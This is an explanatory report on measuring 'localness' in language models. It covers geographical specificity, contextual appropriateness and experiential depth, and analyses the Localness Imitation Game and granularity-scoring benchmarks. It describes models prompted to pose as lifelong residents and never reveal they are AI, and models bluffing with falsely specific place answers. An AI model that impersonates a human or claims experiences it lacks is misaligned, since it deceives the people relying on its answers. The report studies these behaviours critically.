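# Evaluating Localness in Language Models: Geographical Specificity, Contextual Appropriateness and Experiential Depth

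## What localness is and what it takes to measure it

Localness is the degree to which a person or text shows the knowledge, habits and ties of someone who belongs to a place. Computing researchers first used the idea to distinguish residents from visitors among users who posted photographs of a city. Researchers have since applied it to software too. In *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026) observe that people increasingly go to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, for a sense of localness.

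Suppose someone who has just moved to Sedgewater, an invented river town of nine thousand people, asks a chatbot where to buy bread on a Saturday morning. The chatbot might reply that Sedgewater has several charming bakeries and a lively market, which could describe almost any town. Or it might name Hartley's on Canal Street, recommend the rye and suggest arriving before eight. This sounds local, but Hartley's shut four years ago and Canal Street is in the next town. Or it might reply that the bakery at 14 Mill Lane opens at seven and sells loaves and rolls. This is true, but no resident would put it that way. A resident would mention that the rowing club buys all the bread by half past eight, and that everyone hears who is selling up while they queue.

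The charming-bakeries answer lacks geographical specificity, which is how fine-grained an answer's correct knowledge of a place is, from the country down to the street corner. The Hartley's answer fails on contextual appropriateness, which is whether an answer is true of the place and suits its conditions, rules, customs and people. An answer can be true but unsuitable, since a farm shop five miles out, on a road with no pavement, may sell excellent bread and still be useless to someone without a car. The Mill Lane answer lacks experiential depth, which is how well an answer conveys the emotional and social experience of the people who live somewhere. This division is a convenient way to sort tests and is not based on an established standard.

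In one small trial of local knowledge, most of GPT-5's answers were partly correct or vague. For *Collective Narrative Grounding*, Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker (2026) held mapping workshops with 24 Atlanta residents and used what they heard to write twenty questions for the OpenAI model, which they took as representative of the strongest models of the time. They report four fully correct answers, twelve that were partly correct or vague, and three that were wrong (these add up to nineteen, not twenty). The wrong answers typically named the wrong local official, treated two nearby places as one, or gave outdated details of an event. The researchers had picked questions likely to have objective answers, so the trial could not detect answers that were correct but lifeless.

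### Space, place and sense of place

*A Turing Test for "Localness"* (Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) summarises how geographers distinguish space from place. Space is the physical side of a location, while place includes the social relationships and emotional attachments that people have there. Two towns with the same street plan could therefore be quite different places. The coordinates of the bakery on Mill Lane belong to space, while the queue and what people expect to hear in it belong to place.

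Sense of place refers to the meanings people give a place and the attachments they form to it. Jorgensen and Stedman stress psychological and emotional connections that grow out of experience and memory. Manzo adds that feelings of threat make a place important to people, just as feelings of safety do. Lentini and Decortis list five kinds of experience that contribute to sense of place: geometric, sensory, cultural, personal and relational. Harrison and Dourish applied the idea to software design, arguing that an online system gets its sense of place more from shared understandings and behaviour than from spatial layout.

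Questionnaires can measure sense of place. Gao and colleagues gave a standard sense-of-place scale to 230 people in one county of the upper Midwest of the United States and asked whether they considered themselves local. The 119 who said yes averaged 40.5 on the scale and the 111 who said no averaged 36.2, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. That gap is large by the usual conventions, but the groups overlap a good deal, because many people are attached to a town without calling themselves local and some locals are not especially attached. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen local would outscore a randomly chosen nonlocal only about seven times in ten.

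### How computing used to identify locals

In older computing research, researchers seldom asked people about their attachment to a place. They had to decide whether posts about a place came from locals for very large numbers of accounts, and they inferred this from length of residence, repeated check-ins, the locations attached to posts, and the home town in a user's profile. Many studies skipped even this step and treated every post from a place as representative of that place.

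In *The Geography and Importance of Localness in Geotagged Social Media*, Johnson, Sengupta and colleagues (2016) tested the localness assumption, which holds that people who post from a place are local to it. They used about 85 million posts from Twitter, the photo site Flickr and the check-in service Swarm, and the assumption failed for about a quarter of them. It failed more often in rural counties. By one method, locals wrote 82% of the tweets in the larger Twitter dataset in counties where more than 90% of people live in urban areas, compared with 63% in counties where fewer than 10% do. Such errors can change a study's results. An existing technique that ranks American counties by happiness, based on the words in their tweets, placed St. Louis County, Missouri, 162nd. When Johnson and colleagues credited tweets only to counties where their writers counted as local, it dropped to 657th.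 The county was then living through the aftermath of the death of Michael Brown, and tweets from travellers who did not share the fall in mood had masked it.

Johnson and colleagues needed a definition of a local to run these tests, and they found four in use. *Defining and Predicting the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information* (Kariryaa, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) was the first to check these definitions against what people say about themselves. It surveyed 132 Twitter users and compared their answers with their tweets. The table gives each definition as Johnson and colleagues applied it, with a failure from the later survey.

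| Method | Who counts as local to a county | A case where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| n-days | Anyone with posts from the county at least ten days apart | An advertising manager came out as local to 13 states and named four as familiar |
| Plurality | Anyone with at least as many posts from the county as from any other | A man who had moved from Chicago to a small town in Maryland came out as a Chicagoan |
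| Geometric median | Anyone with five or more posts whose central point lies in the county, with half the posts within 30 km of it | A software developer with 35 posts spread over California, Colorado and New Jersey got no home at all |
| Location field | Anyone whose profile names a place in the county | A profile reading "here and there" came out as Florida |

The methods often gave different results. N-days, plurality and geometric median assigned the same county to at most 76.9% of the users that all three could place. Adding the location field lowered the maximum agreement to 16.3%.

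Some of this disagreement is about words. Kariryaa and colleagues read 30 computing papers and found that they used "local" for the place where a person lives, the place where they vote, or any place they know very well, often without saying which. Plurality and the geometric median did reasonably well at finding the city where someone lives, with precision and recall both above 70%. Precision is the share of a method's guesses that are right, and recall is the share of the true places that it finds. Every method had much worse recall for the places people knew very well. One person now living in Muncie, Indiana, had grown up in Largo, Florida, and knew it very well, but had left no trace of it on Twitter. Others said they knew some parts of a city far better than others. The percentages are rough because there were only 132 users, and Kariryaa and colleagues ask for replication, but a bigger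 sample would not help a method find places that a person's Twitter activity doesn't show.

A chatbot neither lives nor votes anywhere, so the meaning of localness that matters for its answers is familiarity with a place, which has to be judged from what it writes. Wikipedia offers some evidence that local ties show up in content. In a small hand-coding exercise, *Not at Home on the Range* (2019) compared editors who concentrated on one area with "fly-by" editors. Rich local information, such as an area's history, culture or well-known people, made up 61.3% of what the locally focused editors added and 24.0% of what the fly-by editors added.

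### What people mean by "local"

To judge localness from the content of an answer, a tester needs an account of which content counts as evidence. The main published account is the localness framework of Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker. They recruited 230 participants for a chat experiment and, before it began, asked each one to explain in writing what being local meant. Two researchers then sorted the replies into themes, which produced a framework of three domains, divided into seven dimensions, 24 components and 88 sub-components.

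The dimensions of the cognitive domain are local knowledge, cultural understanding and a grasp of the environment. Its components range from navigation and history to dialect and "hidden gems". One participant's first example was that "Locals know where to get the best bread", followed by getting to the donuts before they sell out and not walking the wrong way round the square at the farmers' market.

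The physical domain covers time spent in a place (birth, formative years, long residence) and direct contact with the surroundings. One participant's plot in a community garden, for example, had made them feel responsible for the area. The relational domain covers emotional bonds, such as feeling at home, and community ties, such as friendships, civic work and attending events. Another participant had come to feel local after volunteering in village organisations and making friends there.

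The published counts for the 24 components add up to 2,192 mentions, of which 1,263 (58%) are relational. Sense of belonging alone has 283 mentions, compared with 129 for local recommendations, the largest cognitive component. Mentions are a crude measure of importance, since one person can supply several, but the pattern suggests that localness would be hard to test with a quiz.

Locals and nonlocals defined the word differently. Self-described locals made more relational remarks (7.0 on average, against 4.5) and particularly emphasized active participation, such as attending events and joining community initiatives. Nonlocals made about twice as many remarks in the physical domain (3.1 against 1.5), mostly about being born in a place, growing up there and staying for years. Nonlocals had already lived in the area for 4.4 years on average, against 11.1 for locals, and locals varied so much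 (a standard deviation of 10.4 years) that no cut-off in years would separate the groups cleanly.

Gao and colleagues conclude that people define localness in ways that reinforce their own sense of belonging. But people's definitions could also shape whether they feel they belong. Someone born elsewhere who believes that only natives are local will answer that they are not local. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Because every participant came from one university's mailing list, the survey also cannot show whether the framework would look the same outside the United States, or even outside a university town. In a village where families go back ten generations, everyone might well treat birthplace as the most important criterion.

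### Where the dimensions and the framework part ways

Geographical specificity draws mostly on components of the cognitive domain such as navigation, hidden gems and local recommendations. The fit is loose because the framework sorts knowledge by topic, whereas specificity is the level of geographical detail, which can vary within any topic, from food to history to footpaths. Specificity also differs from obscurity, since a street-level fact may appear in an English encyclopedia while a custom observed across a whole country does not. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual test of regional knowledge, separates regional facts found in English-language reference works from knowledge that a model can typically learn only from native-language or specialised regional sources.

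Contextual appropriateness is closest to the framework's cultural components, especially local customs and norms, and to "change awareness", which would have kept the chatbot from recommending Hartley's. But the framework has no component for factual accuracy. People who explain what makes someone a local seem to assume that a local's information is correct. With a language model, accuracy is the first thing to check.

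Experiential depth matches the relational domain fairly well, and it also includes childhood memories, which belong to the physical domain. The rest of the physical domain has no counterpart among the three dimensions. A model has no birthplace or years of residence. It can write about what long residence is like, but if it tells the newcomer that it grew up two streets from the bakery, that claim is false even if it sounds local.

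*MENLO* (2025), a project for judging whether answers in 47 languages read like a native speaker's, makes a similar division. Its scoring guide has separate headings for accuracy, locale relevance, local point of view and completeness. The first two together come close to contextual appropriateness. Local point of view overlaps with experiential depth but has more to do with the audience, so an answer loses marks if it explains the basics of a place to people who live there. Specificity has no separate heading but counts at the top of the scale, where the facts must be deep enough to interest a local.

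### The basic terms of measurement

A test has construct validity if it measures the quality its makers say it measures. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) applies the framework in a large set of questions about American counties. One of its relational indicators, the total number of ballots cast in the 2020 election, shows how a test can fall short. The label is defensible because voting is civic engagement, but hardly any voter could give the total. A correct answer from a model shows recall of a statistic, which is weak evidence of any feel for the community.

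A measure of localness can be consistent without being valid. When Johnson and colleagues looked at the same Twitter users again seven months later, the location field gave the same county for 91% of them, while plurality did so for only 54%. The location field may be consistent partly because people don't update it, since outdated profiles probably caused some of the errors that Kariryaa and colleagues traced.

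For qualities with no single right answer, testers write a rubric, a guide that sets out what an answer must contain to earn each score. *MENLO*'s scoring guide is one. Two people then apply the rubric separately, and the tester works out how often they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two raters who scored at random would sometimes match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k a_k b_k$$

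Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The chance share is the sum of $a_k b_k$ over all categories $k$, where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the fractions of items that each rater puts in category $k$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

In a study by Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker, two raters sorted 1,000 wrong answers into eight types of error and agreed on 87%, with a kappa of 0.852. These figures imply that chance would account for about 12% agreement, close to the one in eight expected if the raters used all eight types equally often. Chance agreement is higher when raters use some categories much more than others. In the GPT-5 trial, nearly two thirds of the answers were labelled "partly correct or vague". If each rater used the categories in the same proportions as the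 final tallies, chance alone would produce 47% agreement, and the raw agreement of 84.2% would give a kappa of about 0.70, but the published figure is 0.812. Nobody can explain the difference without the raters' separate labels, which is a good reason to publish them.

Human raters are slow, so many tests use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. The judge usually receives the question, the answer to be scored and a reference answer that the benchmark stores as correct. *LocalBench* compared its judge with human raters on 200 answers and found that it matched them in 96% of cases, a figure not corrected for chance agreement. Such a judge needs no knowledge of the town, because the reference answer supplies it. This works for facts such as a bakery's opening hours, but there is no single reference answer for what people talk about in the queue outside.

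## How people judge whether someone is local

What people talk about in a bakery queue can't be checked against a stored answer, but someone who has stood in that queue might recognise another regular. Gao and colleagues tested whether people can recognise locals through conversation. Their Localness Imitation Game adapts Alan Turing's 1950 game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with hidden partners and tries to work out who they are. In the new version, one player asks questions and then decides whether the partner is local.

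### How the game works

The 230 players had written the definitions that the localness framework was based on. Those who described themselves as nonlocal were also residents, and many could presumably recommend a restaurant.

The software arranged 145 chats, 85 between two people and 60 between a person and a language model. In each chat, a judge had to decide whether the partner was a local resident of the judge's city. Every partner had instructions to play a local resident convincingly, including those who were local. Judges had to ask at least three questions, and only they could end the chat. The chats lasted about 12.6 minutes on average. Afterwards, the judge gave a verdict with reasons and marked the exchanges that supported it. The judge then did the same for a second question, whether the partner was a person or a model.

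For the model chats, the software randomly chose Meta's LLaMA2-70b, OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Gao and colleagues prompted the model to act as a lifelong resident, keep to one or two sentences, use slang and local references, and never mention being an AI. The software also delayed each reply by about as long as a person would take to type it. The researchers had tuned these settings in pilot tests with 47 people to remove obvious giveaways.

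### Who passed as local

The table shows how often judges decided that their partner was local.

| Partner | "Local" verdicts from local judges | "Local" verdicts from nonlocal judges |
|---|---|---|
| Local person | 22 of 27 (81%) | 15 of 17 (88%) |
| Nonlocal person | 10 of 18 (56%) | 20 of 23 (87%) |
| Language model | 14 of 30 (47%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |

Local judges correctly identified 22 of 27 locals and 8 of 18 nonlocals. Nonlocal judges correctly identified 15 of 17 locals and 3 of 23 nonlocals. Gao and colleagues conclude that people identify locals better than nonlocals, and that localness is an "affirmative" status, meaning that a person has to demonstrate it.

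But a judge who answered "local" every time would recognise every local and miss every nonlocal, without being able to tell them apart. The judges came fairly close to doing this. They gave a "local" verdict to 67 of their 85 human partners (79%), although only 44 (52%) were local. Balanced accuracy corrects for such a leaning by averaging the success rates for the two groups:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{locals recognised}}{\text{all locals}} + \frac{\text{nonlocals recognised}}{\text{all nonlocals}}\right)$$

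Anyone who always gives the same answer scores 50%. The two groups of judges scored:

$$\text{local judges: } \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{22}{27} + \frac{8}{18}\right) \approx 63\%, \qquad \text{nonlocal judges: } \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{15}{17} + \frac{3}{23}\right) \approx 51\%$$

Nonlocal judges did no better than guessing. Local judges did somewhat better, but with only 45 chats, their result could be luck (an exact test on the counts gives a p-value of about 0.09).

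Gao and colleagues report a significant advantage for local judges, who were right in 67% of their chats with people, compared with 45% for nonlocal judges (p = 0.046). Part of that gap comes from the pairings, because locals made up 27 of the local judges' 45 human partners but only 17 of the nonlocal judges' 40, and a higher share of locals favors judges inclined to answer "local". In balanced accuracy, the gap shrinks from 22 points to 12.

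Locals may be better than outsiders at judging whether someone is local. *Evidence that cultural groups differ in their abilities to detect fake accents* (2025) reports that native listeners in Britain and Ireland were better overall than non-natives at spotting a faked accent. Listeners from Belfast, Dublin and Glasgow did especially well.

The leaning towards "local" may come from the game itself. Partners also had to say whether the judge was local, and the published totals appear to combine both players' verdicts. Subtracting the judges' verdicts shows that the partners leaned towards "nonlocal". They correctly identified 30 of 40 nonlocal judges but only 25 of 45 local ones. Nobody had told the judges to pretend, and a person who keeps asking where to eat may sound new in town. If nonlocals are harder to spot when they answer questions than when they ask them, the difficulty comes more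 from the roles than from localness.

### How the models compared with people

Judges called the models local in 25 of 60 chats (42%). Nonlocal people, who were also pretending, passed in 30 of 41 (73%).

Gao and colleagues state that nonlocal judges treated people and models alike, and they support this with a p-value of 6.168, but a p-value cannot exceed 1. Their counts also contradict the claim, since nonlocal judges called 20 of 23 nonlocal people local but only 11 of 30 models. The same test (Kruskal–Wallis, which compares several groups at once) gives 0.00006168 on the published counts. Statistical software writes that as 6.168e-05, so the paper almost certainly left off the "e-05", and the difference is highly significant. Nonlocal judges could not tell locals from nonlocals at all, but they distinguished people from models more sharply than local judges did.

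The judges may have been detecting machines rather than outsiders. They correctly identified 46 of the 60 models as models, though they also mistook 37 of the 85 people for models. One judge gave a "nonlocal" verdict because the answers were "too vague, most likely from AI". A model that knew the city well could still fail this test by sounding artificial, and the number of "local" verdicts doesn't show whether a model failed for that reason or because it lacked local knowledge.

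### What successful judges asked

Judges mostly tested local knowledge. Gao and colleagues coded the chats with the localness framework and found an average of 12.1 references to its cognitive domain, 7.7 to its relational domain and 3.9 to its physical domain. Requests for local recommendations, such as the best place to eat or shop, were the most common component.

"Evaluating Localness in Language Models" compares judges who were right with judges who were wrong, modeling separately whether a topic is missing from a round of conversation and how often it comes up when it is present. Both groups asked about knowledge of the city equally, but relational topics were less likely to be missing from the chats of judges who were right (a coefficient of −0.31, or roughly 27% lower odds). This held for both emotional ties and community life. Cultural topics, such as food traditions and dialect,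 came up about 40% more often in the chats of judges who were right.

The detailed results suggest that successful judges' chats covered more topics in general, so the lesson may be broader than asking about neighbours instead of restaurants. Of the framework's 24 components, 23 were less likely to be missing when the judge was right, including some that hardly anyone raised, such as a personal connection to the local ecosystem. The exception was local recommendations, which nearly everybody asked for.

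It is also unclear whether the judges' questions led to the correct verdicts. Judges leaned towards answering "local", so 37 of their 48 correct verdicts on people were about real locals, compared with 7 of their 37 wrong ones. The coding covered answers as well as questions, so a chat might contain a lot of talk about friends and festivals because the partner had some to talk about, whatever the judge asked. Comparing right and wrong verdicts on nonlocal partners only would help check this, but there are only 11 right ones.

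Gao and colleagues also report that judges narrowed their questions as a chat went on and dropped subjects such as civic life and local customs. Their coefficients suggest the opposite. The values for civic life and customs in later rounds are negative, and a negative value means that a topic was less likely to be missing, which is how they interpret the relational result. On this reading, judges asked less about factual topics such as restaurants as the chat went on, and more about the community.

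The judges' written reasons show more directly why their verdicts were right or wrong. One judge correctly accepted a partner as local because the partner understood the city's culture and "has experienced many seasons" there. Another recognised a nonlocal who did not know what the city was famous for. When judges were wrong, they relied more on birthplace and language. One took a local for a foreign student because the partner's English did not seem native, and another rejected a local who liked the city but did not seem committed to staying for good. Testers who used such verdicts as a score would penalise immigrants who know a town well.

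### What the predictive model predicts

Gao and colleagues then trained a model on the coded chats using XGBoost, a machine-learning method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The model was 83% accurate and had an AUC of 0.91. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

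These figures are good, but they measure how well the model predicts whether the judge is right, rather than whether the partner is local. A positive case here is a chat in which the judge's verdict was correct.

A simple rule does nearly as well at the same task. Judges were usually right about locals and wrong about nonlocals, so predicting "right" for every local and "wrong" for every nonlocal fits 67 of the 85 human chats, or 79%. This rule requires knowing the partner's true status, which XGBoost was not given, but XGBoost could have partly inferred it from coded references to things like long residence and local friends. The comparison is rough because Gao and colleagues do not specify whether each training case was a whole chat or a single exchange. Still, most of XGBoost's 83% could reflect the judges' habit of answering "local".

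The same caution applies to the list of influential features. Gao and colleagues used SHAP, a technique that divides each prediction among the features used to make it, and averaged the size of each contribution. Knowledge ranked first at 0.89, emotional ties second at 0.66, and culture last at 0.28. These averages don't show whether a feature made a correct verdict more or less likely. Knowledge could rank first because good restaurant tips help judges reach the right verdict, or because nonlocals with good tips reliably fool them. Culture's last place is also somewhat at odds with the earlier finding that cultural topics came up more often when judges were right.

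Gao and colleagues suggest that platforms could verify residents with a "Local Knowledge Index", citing the influence of the knowledge features. But a platform would need a model trained to predict who is local, and theirs was trained to predict something else.

### What gave the models away

The judges' remarks about their model partners are more useful than the totals because they describe particular faults. Gao and colleagues used these remarks to derive the three qualities they recommend measuring: geographical specificity, contextual appropriateness, and relational and experiential depth.

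Judges often complained that answers lacked specificity. One thought the partner had "researched some popular businesses" and did not know the hidden gems that a local would. Another found the answers "regionally accurate" but not specific enough to believe. Correct answers were not enough for these two judges, who wanted knowledge that a visitor could not find in a few minutes of searching. A less demanding judge was impressed by a partner who knew a variety of restaurants and shops and had favourite walking trails.

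Two remarks concern appropriateness. One judge wrote, "No one would do the lake loop on a rainy day!" and added that the day's rain left too little time to finish it. Another objected to a partner who planned to reach the farmers' market at 12:30 when it closes at 1. The market would still have been open, but a regular would know not to turn up for the last half hour. Gao and colleagues nevertheless class this remark as a factual error about opening hours. In both cases the place exists and the activity is possible, but a resident would not make the plan.

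The evidence on experiential depth is weaker. Gao and colleagues report that models lost credibility when they showed no attachment to the city and offered no personal anecdotes, but none of the judges they quote explicitly complains of missing attachment. They rely instead on how often the judges' reasons mentioned emotion, which was 0.75 times on average when they judged a model "nonlocal" and 0.25 times when they judged it "local". All the averages they give for these verdicts are multiples of one sixteenth, so they may come from as few as sixteen explanations.

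One judge thought a partner seemed more human because its language was inconsistent. The judge had begun to suspect an AI because the partner knew so much, but then noticed that it wrote "Midwesterner" in one place and "Mid-West" in another, and commented that an AI would *not* be so inconsistent. Gao and colleagues misread this comment as an example of inconsistent language exposing a machine.

The prompt probably caused some of the faults. It instructed models to "respond vaguely or redirect" when unsure of a detail, and judges then complained of vagueness. It limited answers to a sentence or two, which leaves little room for an anecdote. It supplied the city and state but not the date or weather, so models had no information about current conditions, such as rain on the lake, that a human partner could see. The judges' remarks are good evidence of what residents notice but weaker evidence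 of how much local information the models had learned.

### Newer models and other communities

The three models date from 2023 and early 2024 and are now several generations old. No published study appears to have repeated the game with newer models. Two of the game's designers, Gao and Thebault-Spieker, turned instead to a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions with stored answers. Several related experiments suggest how a repeat might go.

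In the closest study, run in Finland in May 2026 and reported in *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026), 36 judges put written questions in Finnish to two hidden respondents, another Finn and ChatGPT 5.2, and tried to decide which was human. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, because Finnish is scarce in training data and everyday speech differs markedly from the written language. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. On a scale from −1 (every judge wrong) to 1 (every judge right), the average was 0.03, but with so few games the uncertainty is wide, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.30 to 0.36. But the judges' verdicts after each question, 178 in all, were also close to an even split.

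Judges who relied on slang were usually wrong. In 23 rounds, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human; 2 of those verdicts were correct, 15 were wrong and 6 were undecided. Memories, tastes and experiences in the answers were a slightly better guide. In the imitation games that sociologists have run between human groups for two decades, however, language has consistently been the surest way to expose an impostor, Segersven and Henttonen report. Even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland struggled to imitate majority Finns. A model trained on enough informal Finnish does not have this difficulty, so local phrasing is now poor evidence that someone has lived in a place.

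In an earlier test with rock climbers, *Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?*, Segersven and Arminen (2025) found that ChatGPT-4 could pass as a climber in several areas of conversation but fell short on what climbing feels like physically. This fits the reports of missing depth in the localness game, but the study was a pilot and tested a model of the same generation as those in the game.

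Judges' decisions also depend heavily on the model's prompt. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a Turing test in which judges picked GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a detailed character to play, and 36% of the time without one. Undergraduates did slightly better than online participants, possibly because they could use shared local knowledge to quiz each other about their campus.

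People may also be losing the ability to recognise a machine. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) covers 786 people who worked in small online groups and then judged their teammates. They labelled AI teammates human 358 times and AI 217 times, and were otherwise unsure. Judges in the localness game had caught more than three quarters of the models. If newer models no longer sound artificial, a repeat of the game would measure localness more cleanly, because judges would less often call a model nonlocal for sounding like a machine.

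A repeat could also remove the leaning towards "local" by making judges choose between two partners. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), judges try to recognise a particular person. Each judge talks to that person and an impersonator at the same time and has to choose between them, so the judge cannot call both genuine. Some rounds also compared a model with the person's friends as impersonators. Judges preferred the model in 7 of 10 such rounds, too few to show a real difference. A test of localness could similarly pair a model with a local in some rounds and with a nonlocal in others.

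Any repeat of the study would also need to cover more places than one university's county. A university city has many popular businesses for a model to name and many residents who arrived as students. In a town as small as Sedgewater, a model might have no well-known places to name, and the judge might expect to know the partner's family.

A larger and fairer version of the game would still reward impersonation, because a model does best when it convinces the judge that it has spent its life in the city, which is never true. Suppose a chatbot told the newcomer to Sedgewater which bakery to visit and when the bread runs out, and added that it was relying on what residents had written. The answer would be excellent, but the chatbot would lose the game immediately because it had revealed that it wasn't a local.

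## Geographical specificity: how finely an answer knows a place

A test of local knowledge can score specificity alone, meaning the finest level of detail at which an answer is still correct, without rewarding a chatbot for pretending to live somewhere. If the newcomer to Sedgewater asks where the rowing club keeps its boats, "by the river" and "in the shed at the bottom of Mill Lane" may both be true, but with only the first answer, the newcomer would still have to search for the boats.

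Accuracy doesn't separate these two answers, and a vague answer is usually harder to get wrong. Length doesn't separate them reliably either. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *Granuscore*, tested whether word count could rank correct answers to the same question from fine to coarse. It ordered 51.5% of pairs correctly, about what chance would give. "San Diego" is a finer answer than "the United States", and a shorter one. A long paragraph about the boat shed's peeling paint may never mention where the shed is. Counting place names doesn't help much, since the names of six towns along the river could come from a road atlas.

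### Hard cases

A false street name still sounds specific. The chatbot that sent the newcomer to Canal Street answered at street level, but the street is in the next town, so the answer is correct only at the level of the wider district. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives a real example in which a model, asked where Xi Jinping was born, named Fuping in Shaanxi Province. The paper's reference answer is Beijing, so the reply is correct only at the country level. A scorer can record both the level an answer claims and the finest level at which it is true. A large gap between the two is a sign of bluffing.

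A sentence that would fit any town has the opposite fault. The line about Sedgewater's charming bakeries may be true, but it stays true if you swap in another town's name. Whether a sentence stays true after the swap depends on which towns you try. For example, "The town floods in February" rules out hill towns but not the neighbours downstream.

Suppose that people in Sedgewater call the iron footbridge "the Rattler". The nickname picks out a single bridge, so it is exactly as specific as the official name. It may also be a sign of familiarity with residents' speech, but that is a separate quality, and many nicknames are coarse ("the Big Apple" covers all of New York). Nicknames can be hard to check, however. *Towards Geocoding Spatial Expressions* (2019) observes that vernacular names such as "the old downtown" are part of a region's culture but are missing from its gazetteer, the database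 that lists place names and their locations. Software that relied on a gazetteer would treat "the Rattler" as a made-up name.

### Ladders and gazetteers

Specificity is usually measured on a scale of geographic levels, such as country, region, city, neighbourhood and street. The scorer picks out the place names in an answer and looks up each one in a gazetteer or map database, using the other names in the answer to choose between places that share a name. The database then supplies the larger areas that contain each place. The scorer compares each place and its containing areas with those for the correct place, and records the most specific level at which they match.

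Ellinger and Groh built such a system for the birth and death places of famous people, using the public database Wikidata. The matching itself introduces errors. In a human check of 25 answers, the software had extracted and matched the places correctly in 21. An earlier review had corrected the matches for 442 saved answers, and the corrections reversed the ranking of the original and retrained versions of one of the four models tested.

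The choice of geographic level can change a result just as much. Stillman and Kruspe (2025), in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, gave language models the coordinates of 20 random points in each of 177 countries and asked which country each point was in. Llama 3-8B, a small model from Meta, named the right country for about 8 points in 20, but a country on the right continent for nearly 17. In Africa, it got the continent right for 15.7 points in 20 and the country for 3.3. In Europe, the figures were 19.0 and 13.3. Scoring only by continent would have missed most of the gap between Africa and Europe.

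An answer can also be measured by distance instead of rungs. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) asked open models for the coordinates of France's 1,000 most populous municipalities and compared the replies with the GeoNames gazetteer. The best model was off by 87 km on average. But some models could not produce the minus sign that marks a longitude west of Greenwich, which moved towns in Brittany far to the east. That may be a fault in writing coordinates, since a model could omit the sign and still know that Brest is on the Atlantic.

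For text with no obvious scale from coarse to fine, Ellinger and colleagues trained Granuscore to estimate granularity from wording alone. It correctly ordered 89% of pairs of answers to the same question, but it uses no reference answer, so it cannot distinguish a true street name from a false one.

### Reference answers at several levels

Barack Obama was born in the Kapiolani Medical Center, in Honolulu and in the United States, *InFact* (2025) points out, and all three are correct answers to the same question. Most benchmarks store only one of them. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, introduced a method called GRANOLA QA, which stores a list of correct answers from finest to coarsest. An answer counts as accurate if it matches anything on the list, and it also gets a score for informativeness:

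$$\text{informativeness} = e^{-\lambda(i-1)}$$

Here $i$ is the position of the finest match on the list, and an answer with no match scores 0. The tester chooses $\lambda$, which sets how quickly credit falls as answers get coarser.

Suppose a tester writes ten questions about where things are in Sedgewater. The questions name the town, so answering "in Sedgewater" earns no points. Each question has three stored answers: the street, the neighbourhood and the side of the river. With $\lambda = 0.5$, these are worth 1, 0.61 and 0.37. The last column of the table shows the results if each wrong answer scores −1 instead of 0.

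| Chatbot's answers | Accuracy | Average informativeness | Average with −1 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a street, right 5 times | 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| A street for 5 questions, all right; a neighbourhood for 5, right 4 times | 90% | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Always the side of the river, right 10 times | 100% | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The chatbot that adjusts its detail to what it knows does best on both informativeness scores. The order of the other two depends on the tester's choices. Always naming a street scores higher than always naming a riverbank when errors carry no penalty, but lower when each error loses a point. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.2 also puts the riverbank ahead, at 0.67. Another problem, which Yona and colleagues acknowledge, is that coarse answers are easier to guess. A chatbot that tossed a coin for the side of the river would average 0.18 without the penalty and −0.32 with it.

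Yona and colleagues tested their method on two versions of Google's PaLM 2, now long outdated, using 12,452 questions. Accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points, because the models tended to give detailed answers even when the details were wrong. The gain approached 20 points when the researchers sampled several answers and had a model report what they had in common. With this method, accuracy held up even for obscure subjects, about which the models could often give a correct but coarse answer. A model that gets every street in a small town wrong may still be able to describe the area correctly in broad terms.

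Ellinger and Groh's successor, from November 2026, replaces the arbitrary $\lambda$ with a count of how many places an answer leaves open. If there are $N$ possible places and an answer at level $\ell$ leaves $n_\ell$ of them, a correct answer scores

$$G(\ell) = \frac{\log(N/n_\ell)}{\log N}$$

The dataset contains 1,092 cities. A correct answer that names only the continent typically narrows these to 307 and scores 0.18. Naming the country narrows them to 32 and scores 0.51, naming the region narrows them to about 4 and scores 0.80, and naming the city scores 1. A wrong answer scores −1 and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model that wrongly placed Xi's birth in Fuping would have scored 1.51 points higher by answering "China".

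This scale scores a neighbourhood or a building no higher than the city, but a test of localness should start below the city level. The formula extends easily to these smaller places. If Sedgewater had 200 streets, with 100 on each bank and 20 in each neighbourhood, the correct bank would score 0.13 and the correct neighbourhood 0.43. These scores are lower than those in the table because knowing the bank only halves the number of possible streets.

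Ellinger and Groh also trained four open models to give the most specific answer that their own repeated attempts mostly agreed on. Average scores on places rose for the three smaller models and fell slightly for the largest. When the researchers removed the penalty for errors, scores on places fell for all four. The smaller models had improved by making fewer false claims, though they also gave less correct detail.

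### Descriptions of whole cities

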